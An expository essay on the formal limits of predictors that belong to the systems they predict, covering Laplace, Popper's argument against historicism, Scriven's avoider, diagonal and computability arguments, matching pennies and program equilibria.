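# Formal limits on predictors that are part of the systems they predict

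## What changes when a predictor belongs to the system it predicts

An embedded predictor is part of the system whose future it predicts. It may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Strictly speaking, every forecaster is embedded, since every forecaster is part of the universe, but for many purposes this makes no difference. For example, an astronomer can forecast an eclipse from the law of gravitation and the positions and speeds of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon. Her own body also pulls on the Moon, but so weakly that she can leave it out of the calculation, and publishing her forecast does not affect the eclipse.

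The same astronomer, whose mathematics is as good as it was for the eclipse, faces a different problem when she bids for a telescope in a sealed-bid auction against three rivals about as clever as she is. She wants to bid slightly more than the highest of them, but their bids depend on what they expect her to bid, which depends on what they think she expects of them. Her own reasoning is therefore one of the things she must know before she can finish reasoning. If her rivals learn her forecast, they will change their bids, and a forecast that was correct will become wrong.

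### Determinism and predictability

Astronomy long set the standard for what prediction could be. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. The French mathematician Laplace retold this story in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795, and generalised it by imagining an intellect that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of every being, and is vast enough to analyse the data. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Laplace thought that human astronomy offers only a feeble idea of this intellect and that the human mind would always remain infinitely far removed from it, which is why the passage opens a book on probability. He held that the path of a single molecule of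 air is as regular as the orbit of a planet, and that we speak of chance only because we do not know enough.

The picture combines determinism and predictability, which are better kept apart. Determinism is the claim that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Predictability means that a predictor can find out beforehand what will happen. In 1982, the philosopher Karl Popper went so far as to define determinism in terms of predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats the two as logically unconnected where the predictors are finite agents in the world. Such agents may be unable to predict a deterministic world because they cannot measure finely enough or compute fast enough, while parts of a world with real chance in it may be highly predictable. The same entry holds that even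 an infinite intelligence, if embedded in a world like ours, could not have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. It suggests that Laplace probably had God in mind. Laplace did not include the intellect he imagined among the things whose motions it computes.

People who doubt Laplace usually appeal to physics, either to chaos, where a tiny error about the present grows into a large error about the future, or to the irreducible chance in quantum mechanics. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, quotes a 1932 letter in which Alan Turing, then nineteen, traced the Laplacian idea to the success of astronomical prediction. Turing thought the idea broke down for atoms and electrons, "our instruments being made of atoms and electrons themselves". He was writing about quantum physics, but his reason is partly about membership, because it depends on the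 measuring device belonging to what it measures.

The obstacles to embedded prediction that matter here do not require chaos or quantum chance. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved theorems about "inference devices", his model of machines that observe, remember or predict. He showed that no such device can be guaranteed to answer every question about its universe correctly, and traced this limit to one property, which is that the devices are embodied in the universe they draw conclusions about. The theorems assume neither chaos nor quantum chance and do not depend on the particular laws of physics, so they would hold even in a clockwork universe. Wolpert takes them to refute Laplace only "in a limited sense". The difficulties in the auction would also arise if the bidders were deterministic machines.

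### Four demands on a prediction

Whether prediction is possible depends a good deal on what we require of it. Suppose a town has two roads to the coast, and a resident who drives there herself forecasts Saturday's traffic.

A forecaster may predict an exact figure or only a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that more than 4,000 cars will take the north road. The two are very different, because a probability can be reliable even when the exact outcome can't be predicted. The weather is chaotic, but Aaronson points out that weather forecasts are arguably very well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70 percent of the days when forecasters give a 70 percent chance of rain. Similarly, nobody can tell when a given radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the odds. Aaronson uses the term "Knightian" unpredictability for the worse case, in which there is no reliable way even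 to assign probabilities to what may happen.

Her method may be guaranteed never to fail, or it may only be right most of the time. A proof that rules out the guarantee doesn't rule out a method that fails one Saturday in a million.

A traffic forecaster may keep her forecast sealed or read it out on the radio. If she announces a jam on the north road, some drivers will take the south road, and the jam may never form. She may try to predict which road her neighbour will take, or only how many cars each road will carry. She can get the totals nearly right without knowing her neighbour's choice.

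These demands vary independently, so showing that prediction is impossible under one combination settles little about the others. Laplace's intellect predicts every molecule exactly and with certainty, but it never has to announce its predictions. It also matters who is predicting, since, as Aaronson observes, a system that one observer cannot predict may be perfectly predictable to another. Someone who watches the auction through a window, unlike the bidders, does not take part in it.

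### The diagonal argument

The diagonal argument is a standard mathematical technique for showing that a guarantee fails. Georg Cantor introduced it to show that no list, even an endless one, contains all the real numbers. Applied to prediction, it builds from any given predictor a case that does the opposite of what that predictor forecasts. Suppose a lamp is either on or off in each of several rounds, and four predictors have written down a forecast for every round.

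| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | **on** | off | on | on |
| Predictor B | off | **off** | on | off |
| Predictor C | on | on | **on** | off |
| Predictor D | off | on | off | **off** |
| What the lamp does | off | on | off | on |

The person at the switch reads the bold entries down the diagonal and each time sets the lamp the other way. Predictor A is therefore wrong in round 1, B in round 2, C in round 3 and D in round 4. Adding predictors does not help, because each new predictor gets another round. Predictor D is still right in three rounds out of four, and in a longer table a predictor could be right in every round but one. The argument rules out a guarantee of being right every time, but not being right most of the time. It also requires that the person at the switch can find out the forecasts. If the predictors had locked them in a safe,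 that person could contradict all four only by luck.

The argument's best-known use is in the theory of computation. A function assigns an output to each input, and it is computable if some program, given any input, finishes after finitely many steps with the right output. This definition sets no practical limit on time or memory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes that some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. If a function is proved not to be computable, then no computer, however large or fast, can compute it.

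The usual example is the halting problem. The University at Buffalo's *The Halting Problem* (2010) states it as whether there is a program that takes any program C and any input i, and outputs "yes" if C eventually stops on i and "no" if it runs forever. Running C and waiting is not enough, since a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day. Suppose that such a program, H, exists. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong whichever answer it outputs, so no such program can exist.

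Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, proved a close relative of this result, and his proof shows the trouble with self-prediction more clearly. He considered machines that print digits, and asked whether a test could distinguish those that go on printing forever from those that get stuck. If such a test existed, one could build a machine that tests every machine in numerical order and copies the first digit of the first one that passes, the second digit of the second, and so on. Eventually this machine reaches its own number. The test cannot mark it as stuck, because by construction each of its steps finishes. But if the test passes it, then to write its next digit it must calculate its own digits up to and including that one, so it gets stuck. Since the test can give neither verdict, no such test exists.

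As far as Turing knew, people might be able to settle any given number of individual cases, but not by one uniform method; they would need an essentially new method from time to time. If the question is only whether a program stops within a million steps, running it for that many steps gives the answer, and the difficulty is the computing resources required.

### Matching pennies

Unlike the lamp, the astronomer's rivals have something to gain from contradicting someone. Matching pennies is the simplest game with this feature. Two players each lay down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. If the coins match, the first player wins a dollar from the second, and if they differ, the second wins a dollar from the first. The table gives the first player's gain and then the second's.

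| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| First player: tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the best outcome, given what that player expects the others to do. In matching pennies, the first player's best response is to match the second player's coin, and the second player's is to show the opposite side. If the first player shows heads, the second does best to show tails, but then the first does best to switch to tails, the second to heads, and the first back to heads. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, each of which is a best response to the others. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) write in *Strategic games* that "no deviation by any player leads to" an outcome which that player prefers. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium in fixed actions, because one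 player would always prefer to have turned their coin over.

Matching pennies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which choose among actions with fixed probabilities. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) derives it by letting the first player choose heads with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. The first player wins if the coins match, which happens with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), or 1 − *q* + *p*(2*q* − 1). If *q* is 0.6, the first player wins with probability 0.4 + 0.2*p*, and does best by always choosing heads, which wins 60 percent of the time. But the second player would then do better by switching to tails. Similarly, if *q* is below one half, the first player does best by always choosing tails, and the second player would then do better by switching to heads. *p* drops out of the formula only when *q* is exactly one half, and the first player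 then wins half the time whatever *p* is. A similar calculation for the second player shows that *p* must also be one half, so the game's only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability one half.

At the equilibrium, each player may know the other's strategy perfectly, and so have a correct probabilistic forecast of the next coin, yet be unable to profit from it. Ohio State University's *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium* notes that a player who mixes half and half guarantees an expected payoff of zero, so nobody need be "consistently outwitted". The result does not require the players to act randomly. On another reading, which Osborne also gives, half of the people in each role always choose heads, the other half always choose tails, and the players are paired at random. Each person's choice is then fixed, and anyone can forecast the proportions in the population, but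 the odds against a stranger are still even. It is harder to explain how players who do not yet know one another's strategies would reach this equilibrium. Once they are there, every value of *p* gives a player the same expected payoff, so neither has a positive reason to stay at one half.

### Three effects of membership, and four views of them

Belonging to the system can affect a predictor in three ways. First, a complete forecast of the system must include the predictor's own conduct, including the making of the forecast, which is the step where Turing's machine got stuck. Self-reference also arises indirectly when the system contains other predictors, because the astronomer who predicts her rivals must predict their predictions of her. Second, an embedded predictor has only part of the system's matter and time to compute with, and some of what it has to model may be as complicated as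 itself. Third, other members of the system may learn the forecast, or guess it from what the predictor does, and change their behaviour. A machine or person that learns a prediction of its own behaviour and then does something else is a counterpredictive device. Laplace's intellect, which has unlimited powers and does not reveal its forecasts, meets none of these difficulties.

Popper and Wolpert hold that it is logically impossible for a predictor inside a system to foresee everything about that system, even if the system is fully deterministic and no matter how good the predictor is.

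Others attribute the obstacle to conflict and competition. Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who study learning in games, argued that rational opponents may never learn to predict one another. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that if market prices already reflected all available information, nobody would have a reason to pay to gather it.

A more hopeful approach is to look for self-consistent forecasts, which remain correct after their own effects are counted. The traffic forecaster would look for a forecast of the number of cars on the north road that would come true if every driver heard it. Such a forecast is a fixed point of the function that takes each announced forecast to the number of cars that would then turn up, meaning that the function maps it to itself.

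The remaining view is that forecasting the population is enough. An individual driver or penny player may be impossible to predict, but road planners want to know how many cars will come, and that total may be steady even though individual drivers' choices vary.

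## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Popper came to the problem of prediction through politics. He was arguing against historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws or patterns that social scientists can discover and use to predict the future. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, counts Plato, Hegel, Marx and Oswald Spengler among the thinkers Popper had in mind. Marx, for example, expected feudalism to give way inevitably to capitalism, and capitalism to socialism.

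Popper thought that astronomers' success in using the laws of motion to predict eclipses had made it seem respectable to believe that laws of history could be used to predict revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he replied that scientific predictions are typically conditional: if X happens, Y will follow. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, so they know that the conditions will continue to hold. Modern society is not such a system. This argument depends on what societies happen to be like, and Popper wanted a stronger one. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he announced a refutation that rested on "strictly logical reasons".

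### The argument of 1957

The preface gives the argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
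5. Therefore the historicists' basic aim is mistaken, and historicism collapses.

McDonough uses Thomas Malthus to illustrate the move to the third step. Malthus predicted that a growing population would outrun its resources, causing mass starvation. He reasoned from the best knowledge of his day but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and managing land. The example shows that new knowledge can make a forecast wrong, but not that it always will.

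Marx is a more interesting example because his own book was part of the new knowledge. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak, and change their practices in time to prevent the revolution. Marx was an embedded predictor whose forecast did not account for its own effect.

Popper immediately limited his conclusion. An economist may still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. The argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it. The third step is therefore much weaker than it sounds. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that even if nobody can foresee all the important developments, somebody might still foresee a few, and the end of capitalism might be one of them. A follower of Popper would presumably answer that some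 unforeseen discovery could always save capitalism. Perhaps it could, but we would need historical evidence to tell how much capitalism's survival depends on discoveries.

The first step has a similar difficulty. It generalises about what has driven history so far, and Popper needs it to hold in the future as well, since otherwise nothing follows about what we can predict. His argument against laws of history thus relies on something that looks like a modest law of history. Wars, universities and research budgets also affect the growth of knowledge, so a forecaster who understood them might be able to predict something about that growth. These objections don't defeat the argument, because the first step is very plausible, but they do mean that only the second step could be purely a matter of logic.

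### Stating a discovery before it happens

Popper found the second step convincing in itself. If human knowledge grows at all, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 rather than a future discovery.

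In *The Open Universe*, published only in 1982, Popper argued that one cannot get around this by predicting a discovery without understanding it. Suppose a physiologist with a perfect theory of hands and pens could work out which marks a physicist will make in her notebook ten years from now. The physiologist could write down those marks today, and people could then read them and act on them today.

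So far the claim is close to a definition, since anyone who can state a discovery now has already made it. An article in Mises Wire objects that it is only a definition. On the article's account, Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later but don't know now. It follows that we know none of it now, but not that there will be any, or that we can't predict what people will accept as knowledge. The article compares this to a professor telling his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the right answer to a question whose right answer they don't know. The professor's reason is a tautology, so a student may still get full marks.

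The objection seems right. Popper's own favourite example of a scientific test, the discovery of Neptune, shows why­.

 

Uranus was not moving as Newton's mechanics required, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently calculated where an unseen planet must be to explain its motion. Astronomers then looked for the planet and found it. If knowledge means what scientists accept, as Mises Wire takes Popper to mean, then Adams and Le Verrier used scientific methods to predict a piece of future knowledge. Popper could reply that their calculation was already the discovery and that the telescope only confirmed it. But that reply would make any successful prediction of a discovery count as the discovery itself, so no case could be a counterexample to his claim.

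Only a narrow part of Popper's argument remains true, namely that nobody can write down an idea that nobody has yet had. History gives us good reason to expect many such ideas, as Mises Wire grants, but that expectation is a conjecture from past experience.

### A machine that calculates its own future

Popper accepted that the sentence about today and tomorrow was not a proof, and said that he had one elsewhere. McDonough, who leaves the formal proof aside, explains Popper's confidence by his indeterminism. Popper held that the world is less like a clock, which runs regularly and can be taken apart when it fails, than like a cloud. That may be so, but it is not a strictly logical reason why future knowledge cannot be predicted. Popper's proof is supposed to show that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, even in a world that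 runs like a clock, so it is not meant to depend on indeterminism.

Popper first argued for this in 1950, in two papers on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics, and he returned to it in *The Open Universe*. The main idea is that predicting takes time. Suppose a machine is asked at noon to state exactly what its own memory will contain at one o'clock, and it simulates itself step by step to find out. It must first record its present state, which takes, say, ten minutes. Each simulated step then takes at least one real step, so simulating the hour takes at least an hour. The answer arrives at ten past one or later, too late to be a prediction.

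In general, suppose recording the present state takes *s* minutes and simulating one minute takes *c* minutes. A prediction for *t* minutes ahead is ready after *s* + *ct* minutes. If *c* is 1 or more, that is later than *t*, however large *t* is. A faster machine does not help, because it has to simulate itself rather than the slower machine.

The argument works only if a machine has no shortcut to its own future states. Astronomers can predict the Moon's position without following it second by second, and some machines can predict themselves in the same way. For example, a machine that spends an hour counting seconds can tell at noon that its counter will be 3,600 higher at one. So the proof cannot cover every machine and every question about it. Popper might reply that he was concerned with results a machine has to work for, such as the solution of a hard equation. But a machine that finds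 a shortcut to the solution has the solution earlier, which returns the argument to the near-definitional claim that nobody can have a result before first having it.

A second difficulty is that the machine may not have enough memory to hold the prediction. Its memory at one o'clock will contain the prediction, so a complete prediction must also describe itself. Programs can do something similar. A program can print its own full text by using one passage twice, once as instructions and once as material to copy. But a machine whose memory is full of irregular data has no room for a complete list of that data as well. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books, had rejected Laplace's picture on the similar grounds that no calculator smaller than the universe could contain the information it would need.

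The 1950 papers also include an argument from logic. Kurt Gödel had proved that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, explain how Popper applied this. Suppose we ask a predictor today whether it will be able to say tomorrow that all the information it then holds is consistent. Popper suggested that because the predictor cannot settle tomorrow whether that information is consistent, it cannot settle today's question about its own future behaviour either. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a better predictor that answers every purely mathematical question with an error message, which would make its behaviour tomorrow easy to predict. Their reply is sound against the argument as they report it.

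They are no more impressed by the arguments from time and space, which they think show only what a finite predictor cannot measure, store or compute. A predictor with unlimited powers would not face these obstacles. They think later writers made the stronger case, including Scriven, whose *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* considered a person set on defying predictions. Their criticism of Popper's claim to have found a purely logical barrier is fair. But every predictor anyone builds will have limited time and memory, so in practice the arguments from time and space may matter more than the logical ones.

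*The Open Universe* also contains an argument that does not depend on self-prediction. To predict the future to a given accuracy, one has to know how accurately to measure the present. Popper used a result of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard to show that this question has no answer for systems now called chaotic. The difficulty applies to any observer who has to measure the system, whether inside or outside it.

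### From one machine to a society

Popper's proof concerns a machine predicting itself, but historicists ask a few members of a society to predict the rest. To cover this case, Popper argued that his proof, being purely logical, applies to predictors of any complexity, and that a society of predictors who exchange results is itself a very complex predictor. So if no predictor can foresee its own future results, no society can foresee its own future knowledge.

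Suppose that one laboratory can simulate another quickly enough to learn its results a year early. The first laboratory can then predict the second's discovery, but the two together have simply made that discovery a year sooner. To predict what the pair will know, someone would have to simulate the first laboratory as well, including its simulation of the second. If a third laboratory did this, it would become part of the society whose future knowledge has to be predicted.

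The first laboratory might keep its forecast secret, so that the second goes on as before. Popper replied that a forecast of the whole society must then also predict that the secret will hold, and that whether the first laboratory keeps its secret may depend on what it learns in the meantime.

None of this applies to a predictor outside the system. If a computer that is not part of the first machine runs twice as fast, *c* is one half, and its prediction for one o'clock is ready after 10 + 30 minutes, at 12:40. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish this external predictability from embedded predictability, where the predictor is part of the system, and hold that determinism guarantees only the external kind. Izolda Takács goes further and concludes that an omniscient predictor cannot exist "even in a Platonic sense", but Popper's proof does not support this, because it concerns only predictors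 that have to predict themselves.

An outside predictor does not need to be superhuman to predict what other people will learn. A mathematics teacher can predict in September that her pupils will know Pythagoras's theorem by Christmas, and can write the theorem down, because she already knows it. Popper thought that anyone who wanted to predict the growth of someone else's knowledge reliably would need to have a large part of that knowledge, and would have to be superhuman to do this for a whole society. His argument therefore has little force against a predictor that knows much more than the people it predicts. It has most force against predictors that know about as much as the others, or that are themselves at the frontier of what anyone knows.

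Even there, the proof covers less than Popper wanted, because it only concerns a complete account of the predictor's future state. A historicist needs much less than that, and there may be a shortcut to a rough answer even when there is none to the complete one.

### Predicting the pace of progress

Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Defenders of prediction like this example, which Mises Wire mentions, because it shows that people can predict the general form of a discovery without knowing its details. One can also leave out the general form and predict only how much progress there will be, or by what date.

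Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence are often of this kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. A forecaster might say in January that the best system's score on some benchmark will rise from 40 percent to between 60 and 75 percent by December. This forecast is precise enough to be proved wrong, but it does not describe the methods that will produce the improvement, and she need not know them. If she could describe them, she could start building the system at once, like the person who foresaw the internet in 1957.

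If she makes many such forecasts and they are well calibrated, she has predicted something about the growth of knowledge by scientific methods. That contradicts Popper's second step if the step is read literally, but not if it is read as a claim about the content of discoveries. A single success would prove little, since she might have been lucky, and a single miss would not show that Popper was right, since people also misjudge things that are predictable.

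Popper's best reply here is his distinction between laws and trends. A law holds universally, whereas a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. If the forecaster has merely extended a line on a graph, she is relying on those conditions to continue, and one of them may be that researchers keep finding new methods at the usual rate. She can't check that condition by inspecting the methods, because they don't exist yet. This is a good reason to give a wide range and to trust the forecast less the further ahead it reaches, but it falls well short of showing that the forecast is logically impossible.

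The score also leaves out much that a historian would want to know. It may rise because somebody had a new idea, developers spent more on computing, or the test questions got into the training data. Only the first is a discovery in Popper's sense. Two discoveries that raise the score equally may also have quite different consequences. If one works only in enormous data centres, a few rich companies will control the resulting systems, but if the other runs on an ordinary laptop, almost anyone can use them. A forecaster could therefore predict the score exactly without knowing who will control the systems.

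## Can an agent simulate an equal that is simulating it?

Popper's machine got stuck because it had to simulate itself. A machine that simulates only its rival gets stuck in the same way if the rival is simulating it.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later wrote the founding book of game theory with John von Neumann, illustrated this in 1928 with a chase from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, hoping to cross to the Continent, and sees Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, on the platform. The train stops at Canterbury on the way. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait at Dover, so he gets out at Canterbury, and Moriarty passes him. But if Moriarty had foreseen this, he would have stopped at Canterbury too, and if Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on to Dover. Each further step of reasoning reverses the best choice,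 and the steps never end. Morgenstern thought that only an arbitrary decision could end the chain, however much the two men knew. He and von Neumann later treated the chase as a version of matching pennies, with Moriarty as the player who wants to match. The mixed-strategy equilibrium gives the probability with which each man should get out at Canterbury, but neither man can use it to determine where the other will actually get out.

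Suppose Holmes and Moriarty each leave the decision to a computer program that can read the other's code. Moriarty's program runs Holmes's and picks the same station, while Holmes's runs Moriarty's and picks the other station. Moriarty's program begins by starting Holmes's, which starts a copy of Moriarty's, which starts a copy of Holmes's, and no copy ever reaches the line where it picks a station. If Moriarty's program finished after *m* steps and Holmes's after *h*, then *m* would be larger than *h*, because the *m* steps include a complete run of Holmes's program. For the same reason, *h* would be larger than *m*. Both cannot be true, so neither program finishes, however fast the computers are. The same happens to two friends who want to meet if each one's program runs the other's to find out where to go.

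### Scriven's avoider

Scriven's 1965 argument, which Rummens and Cuypers preferred to Popper's, concerns a predictor and a person who wants to prove the predictor wrong. If she has the predictor's data about her and enough computing power, she can work out what the predictor will conclude and then do something else. She is therefore a counterpredictive device even when the predictor keeps the prediction secret.

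Scriven stated three conditions. The avoider chooses rationally and is physically able to take any of *n* options. Surprising the predictor is worth more to her than any difference between the options themselves. She knows what data the predictor has and can finish calculating before she must choose. Suppose the data imply that she will take option 3. She works this out too and takes another option, so what the data implied was false. The data therefore imply either a false prediction or none. The predictor can't fix this by foreseeing her defiance and changing the forecast, because she duplicates the final forecast as well.

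The avoider could also choose at random, but the predictor would still have a 1 in *n* chance of guessing right. If a surprise is worth *u* to her, duplicating the prediction therefore gains her *u*/*n* more on average, or half of *u* with two options and a hundredth of *u* with 100. Scriven thought she could defeat forecasts of frequencies too. If the predictor concludes that she will choose from the first half of the list 70 percent of the time, she can do so 30 percent of the time. However, with *n* options she can falsify the predictions of at most *n* − 1 predictors who all disagree. If two forecasters disagree about which of two roads she will take, for example, they cannot both be wrong.

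In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's argument needs a premise he had overlooked. The predictor's failure is only interesting if the predictor had time to finish the calculation, since otherwise a better predictor might have succeeded. The avoider must have time to finish as well. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven took for granted that some pair of amounts would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise, and they saw no reason to accept it.

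If working through an opponent's calculation always takes an hour longer than the opponent has available, the outcome depends on which agent has more time.

| Predictor has | Avoider has | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | 10 hours | Only the predictor finishes, and the prediction is right |
| 11 hours | 12 hours | Only the avoider finishes, and the predictor has to guess |
| 10 hours | 10 hours | Neither finishes, and both have to guess |

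The premise is easy to miss because "both can in principle do enough calculation" has two meanings. It can mean that any given avoider could be outcomputed by some predictor, and any given predictor by some avoider. It can also mean that there is a pair who can both finish calculating against each other, which doesn't follow from the first meaning. Scriven might let the avoider calculate for as long as she needs, but then the predictor may too, and neither ever stops, like the programs of Holmes and Moriarty.

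Lewis and Richardson did not prove that the premise is false. They rejected it mainly because it leads to Scriven's conclusion, which probably would not have persuaded Scriven. The step count for the two programs is a better reason, because it proves the premise false whenever each party can learn the other's conclusion only by running the other's whole calculation. It does not apply to an avoider who can get the information more easily, such as from the predictor's secretary.

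Scriven did not show that a person could be unpredictable to everyone. But Lewis and Richardson concede in a note that for any predictor, there is some avoider it can't predict. For an agent among its equals, this concession matters more than their reply to Scriven, because the agent is in the last row of the table.

### How much more computing a predictor needs

In the table, one extra hour was enough. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in the year Scriven's chapter came out, describes in general what extra time makes possible. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) connects the theorem with the halting problem.

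Let *t*(*n*) and *T*(*n*) be two limits on how many steps a program may take on an input of length *n*. *On the Existence of Weak One-Way Functions (2016)* reviews a version of the time hierarchy theorem which states that if *t* log *t* becomes negligible compared with *T* as inputs get longer, some yes-or-no question can be answered within *T* steps but not within *t*. The proof uses a time-limited version of Contrary, the program that defeats H in the halting problem. Given any program, it runs that program on the program's own text for *t* steps and then outputs the opposite answer. The simulation takes about *t* log *t* steps, multiplied by a constant, so it fits within *T* for long inputs. Every program limited to *t* steps is therefore wrong about its own text.

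In general, a predictor can't be much faster than the programs it predicts, but it may not need to be much slower either. Aaronson points out that one program can simulate any *n*<sup>2</sup>-step program in *n*<sup>2.0001</sup> steps. If Alice wants to predict Bob, she needs only "a bit more computational power than Bob has", so Aaronson sets computational obstacles aside. If she seals her forecast in an envelope, she can prove afterwards that she knew what he would do.

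The exponent describes how the required computation grows for extremely long inputs. On an actual computer, running a program inside a simulator might take two or ten times as long as running it directly. A predictor that only has to simulate one Bob can probably get enough computing power to do this. But if Alice and Bob are equals, neither has the extra power needed to simulate the other. The required computation also grows with the number of people to predict, so an agent simulating 99 others, each as powerful as itself, needs about 99 times its own computing power, even if none of the others is simulating anyone.

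Aaronson doubts that Alice could predict Bob reliably without fully simulating him. Bob might base his choice on whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an odd number of letters, and a machine that could predict this would practically contain a copy of Bob. Prediction is much easier if it can be less reliable. Aaronson once wrote a program that guessed which of two keys a user would press next, using only crude patterns in the earlier presses. It was right about 70 percent of the time because people are bad at choosing randomly.

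### Predictors that learn from what they see

That program learned from a sequence, without access to the user's brain. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a diagonal argument that no program can learn every sequence with a rule behind it. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to build a logic of learning from experience. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a universal learning machine.

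Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* gives a short version of the argument. A predictor reads a string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. Given any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs it on the string so far and then outputs the other digit. For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and afterwards always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The program outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Although this pattern is simple, the predictor is wrong every time, whereas the lamp in the earlier table proved each of four predictors wrong once. If a predictor gives probabilities instead, the program outputs whichever digit it rates less likely, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

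Legg then asks how much a predictor can learn if it can't learn everything. He shows that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be at least roughly that complex. He measures the complexity of a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and measures a predictor's complexity the same way. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. For any predictor, a program made of the predictor plus a few extra lines generates a sequence it can't learn, so that sequence's complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most some constant, *c*. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence it can't learn must have a complexity above *n*, so the predictor's own complexity must be more than *n* − *c*.

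Being about as complex as a sequence can also be enough to predict it. Legg describes a predictor of complexity only slightly above *n* that runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel and follows one whose output fits the digits so far. For *n* = 1,000, that means about 2<sup>1001</sup> programs, so nobody could run it. A similar result holds for limits on time. Flipping each of a predictor's guesses produces a sequence that defeats it, and this takes hardly longer than making the guesses.

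These theorems describe the worst case. A predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually learn a sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros, even though the sequence is far more complex than the predictor. Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that learns every computable sequence, but it is not itself computable. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) generalises Putnam's argument to show that this approach does not provide a universal method of prediction. Every learning method has to make assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

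An agent predicting its equals might reasonably assume that none of them is running a copy of it in order to contradict it. An opponent would need both a motive and a way to reproduce the agent's guesses, such as its code. People who bet against each other have the motive, but people who want to work together often want to be predicted correctly.

### Ending the chain of simulations

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

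In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs that read each other's code and then choose the players' actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it therefore cooperate, and each can predict the other without running it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that this arrangement is very fragile, because two slightly different versions of the program defect against each other.

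*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a more robust program that simulates its opponent and still finishes. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program reading its own code, and copies what the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability *e* of being the last. The chain has exactly *k* levels with probability *e*(1 − *e*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>, and the average is 1/*e* levels, counting the real program as the first. If *e* is 0.05, the average is 20 levels, and only about one chain in 170 is longer than 100.

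The innermost program cooperates without simulating its opponent, the program simulating it copies this, and so on up to the real program, so the two always cooperate. A program that always defects gets 5 points with probability 0.05 and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.2, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. It cannot cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both cases. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, with deeper levels of simulation corresponding to earlier rounds. Kovarik (2024) shows that a related arrangement, in which the agents jointly watch a simulation that contains further simulations, each with a small chance of failing, is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly.

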